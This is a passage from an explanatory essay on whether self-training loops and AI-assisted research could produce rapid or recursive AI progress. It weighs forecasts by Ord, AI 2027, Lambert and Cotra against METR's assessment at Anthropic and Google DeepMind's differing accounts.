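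Several other inputs came from outside the agent. GLM-5.3, a separate language model, wrote the examples from which the agent first learned to formulate rules. The environments supplied the tasks and rewards, and ALFWorld also supplied some information about the conditions for success during training. FrontierSD also used more computation per update than GRPO, with up to 40 extra short responses for each attempt. The agent itself supplied the attempts, the later rules and the teacher's predictions.

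Over 150 updates, the teaching point moved later within failed attempts in seven of eight combinations of model and environment. This fits the idea that the agent was mastering earlier steps, although the mix of failed tasks also changed during training. In six of the eight combinations, the method found a teaching point in a smaller share of attempts as training went on. For the larger model on WebShop, that share fell from about 75% to 34%. As the agent improves on a fixed set of tasks, the method therefore finds less to teach, and further gains would eventually require harder tasks.

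## Could such loops drive rapid AI progress on their own?

In the loops described so far, developers supplied many of the tasks, checks and tools that sustained the gains. The case for rapid progress is that a general enough model could supply much of this itself, and that each round would then produce better training data for the next.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) uses AlphaGo Zero as his model and says he thinks an amplify-then-distill loop could lead to explosive growth. He describes two ways to use more inference, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, during training. In the first, a reasoning model writes many proofs, programs and essays, a filter keeps the best, and developers add them to the text they use to train a new model from scratch. This would ease a shortage of good training text, so developers could go back to scaling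 up training as before. In the second, developers run the amplify-then-distill loop, with long reasoning as the amplifier.

By his rule of thumb, multiplying inference by 10 is worth roughly as much as multiplying pre-training computation by 5, so 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the pre-training. For the gains to compound, distillation has to keep much of this improvement, and the new model has to benefit about as much again from extra inference. Ord assumes that each distilled model falls short of the amplified system but beats the previous model, as in Go. He calls it "not at all clear" that this would work for language models. The loop might plateau early, need ever larger networks, or succeed only in areas such as mathematics and coding.

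He also worries that the loop might need too many rounds, or that each round might take too long. He puts AlphaGo Zero's total at 1,960 rounds, but this appears to be a slip. At 25,000 games a round, the 4.9 million games he cites make 196 rounds, and the 29 million games of the 40-day run make about 1,160, or one round every 50 minutes. If a round took a week for a language model, 1,160 rounds would take 22 years, so the loop would need much faster rounds or far fewer of them.

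### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines a leading company with early versions of the loop working by 2026 on mathematics and coding problems with clear answers. By March 2027, the company's models can also judge less clear-cut work, such as the quality of a finished product, and the loop starts to bring very large gains across many tasks. The gains are this broad because the scenario assumes that a model's judgement becomes good enough to replace an answer key. Many of the self-training experiments had problems with this step.

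This part of the forecast is untested because March 2027 is still to come, but the scenario's forecasts for the speed of research can already be compared with events. In the scenario, AI assistance makes algorithmic progress, meaning better methods at a fixed amount of computation, 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was several months ahead of that schedule by the autumn of 2026. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the predicted loop sped up the research.

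### Equal gains at rising cost

Each round uses computation to generate the amplified samples and to train the model. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each and trains on one of them. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one, so generating the samples takes about 95% of the computation. If the remaining problems are harder and the success rate halves, the model needs twice as many tries for each correct solution, and the computation per round nearly doubles. Doubling the size of the network, one of the possibilities that worried Ord, would also double the computation per token.

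In the following example, every round adds 10 points of ability and costs twice as much as the one before:

| Round | Ability afterwards | Cost of the round | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 512 | 1,023 |

This loop compounds at a steady rate with each round. But a developer who can spend one unit a month finishes the first round in a month, while the tenth alone takes almost 43 years. If the budget doubles every month, each round takes the same amount of time, so the loop gains a steady 10 points a month even though spending grows exponentially.

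Progress would accelerate if the model's new abilities reduced the computing time later rounds needed. If the first round took a month and each round also made computation three times as efficient, each round would take 2/3 as long as the one before. Any number of rounds would then take less than 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 months in total. Real rounds take some minimum time and efficiency can't triple forever, but this is the arithmetic behind predictions of explosive progress. Such progress would require the model to improve the process of building models, which is a broader task than producing answers to train on.

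Rising budgets can also hide rising costs for a while. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the budget, a developer can increase its share tenfold only twice. After that, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget.

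### Lambert's argument from friction

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, accepts that models will become central to building their successors but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says recursive self-improvement requires that models keep producing better models, that each improvement lead to a bigger one, and that the process not lose efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction undermines all three, and that adding computation and agents brings more loss and repetition.

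One source of friction is that research is easiest to automate when it has a single measurable goal, such as lowering a model's error in predicting text. Users don't necessarily find the model with the lower error more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He thinks the best researchers get many ideas to work together, and an agent that is good at improving one score may be bad at this.

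He also relies on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The supporting evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI, because a count of patents is a poor measure of their value and human inventors, unlike AI systems, can't be copied. The argument about narrow goals is stronger, because language-model loops have had the same problem on a small scale, with training improving one score and lowering others.

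| | Gain | Loss | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Could stay large for many rounds, as in Go | Smaller than the gain in each round | Possibly general, possibly only areas such as mathematics and coding |
| *AI 2027* | Very large from early 2027 | Small enough for the loop to keep going | First tasks with clear answers, then work that a model has to judge |
| Lambert | Real, but roughly constant over time | Grows with the amount of computation and the number of agents | Mostly tasks with one measurable goal |

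Lambert's linear progress means steady gains rather than a plateau, like the loop in the first section that gained 40 points in every round. Such gains could still change a great deal. He and those who expect an explosion disagree about whether the gains get larger over time.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. This is a serious weakness in a loop that runs without people, but it matters less at a company where researchers choose the questions and stop failing experiments. Later models may also do better.

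### What METR measured at Anthropic

The best reply to Lambert is the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress has already sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The assessment covers AI help with all kinds of research and engineering and doesn't isolate the effect of training models on their own amplified output, so it bears only indirectly on amplify-then-distill loops.

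METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind on which Lambert would expect progress.

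METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. She treats capability as the product of training computation and better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computation, better methods must contribute three units, which means arriving three times as fast.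 Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest ideas have been found. Anthropic's staff informally report that their own work is about twelve times faster, which is consistent with that estimate, although people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

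This calculation includes the diminishing returns that Lambert emphasises, since ten times the labour only doubles progress. Cotra, though not responding to Lambert, suggests that AI assistance may grow fast enough to outweigh them. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The data so far show progress speeding up once, from a slower linear trend to a faster one. This could be the start of an explosion, or Lambert's linear progress could continue at the faster rate. More measurements over the next year should help to show which is happening.

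The same conversion changes the comparison with *AI 2027*. At METR's main estimate of 1.9, better methods would be arriving about 2.8 times as fast as before, close to what the scenario expected for January 2027. At 1.4, they would be arriving 1.8 times as fast, roughly on schedule for October 2026, and at 1.1, only 1.2 times as fast, well behind schedule. Mowshowitz's claim that Anthropic is months ahead therefore depends on which analysis is used.

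### How much of the speed-up came from spending?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computation for experiments as well. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, but computation for experiments is a separate input. Karthik Tadepalli uses a model in which

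**software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45**

Progress doubles if labour and computation both double, but rises by 46%, less than half of that increase, if only labour doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the additional computation is counted. His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and figures for its actual spending on experiments would be stronger evidence.

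This matters more than the exact percentage for whether AI could drive progress by itself. An acceleration that needs matching growth in spending can last only as long as the company can keep raising its budget. Better models can help by bringing in revenue, but the loop then depends on customers and investors, so it is no longer improving models on its own.

### Google DeepMind's differing accounts

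Google DeepMind's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant speed-up in the lab's own progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that the lab attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment. Yet AI was writing over 75% of the lab's production code. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If people still have to direct and check the work, or if experiments must wait for computation, writing code faster may barely speed up research.

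By contrast, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that AI development at the company was speeding up and that models had begun to help build their successors, according to *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International connects his remarks with a faster launch schedule, which included four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

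These statements don't necessarily contradict the safety report. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the rate of progress stays the same, for instance if the work is also getting harder. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that some companies count any AI contribution to a better model as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work fully autonomously. The safety report compares measured rates, so it is better evidence about acceleration up to October than the executives' remarks, though it can't rule out a change since then.

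A remark by Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement for Gemini at Google, comes closer to describing such a loop. Jain wrote that requests for post-training resources were shifting from chips to quotas for using Argon. This could mean that Argon writes or selects training data for later models, which would be amplification followed by distillation. The remark is equally consistent with Argon working as a research assistant that writes code and runs experiments.
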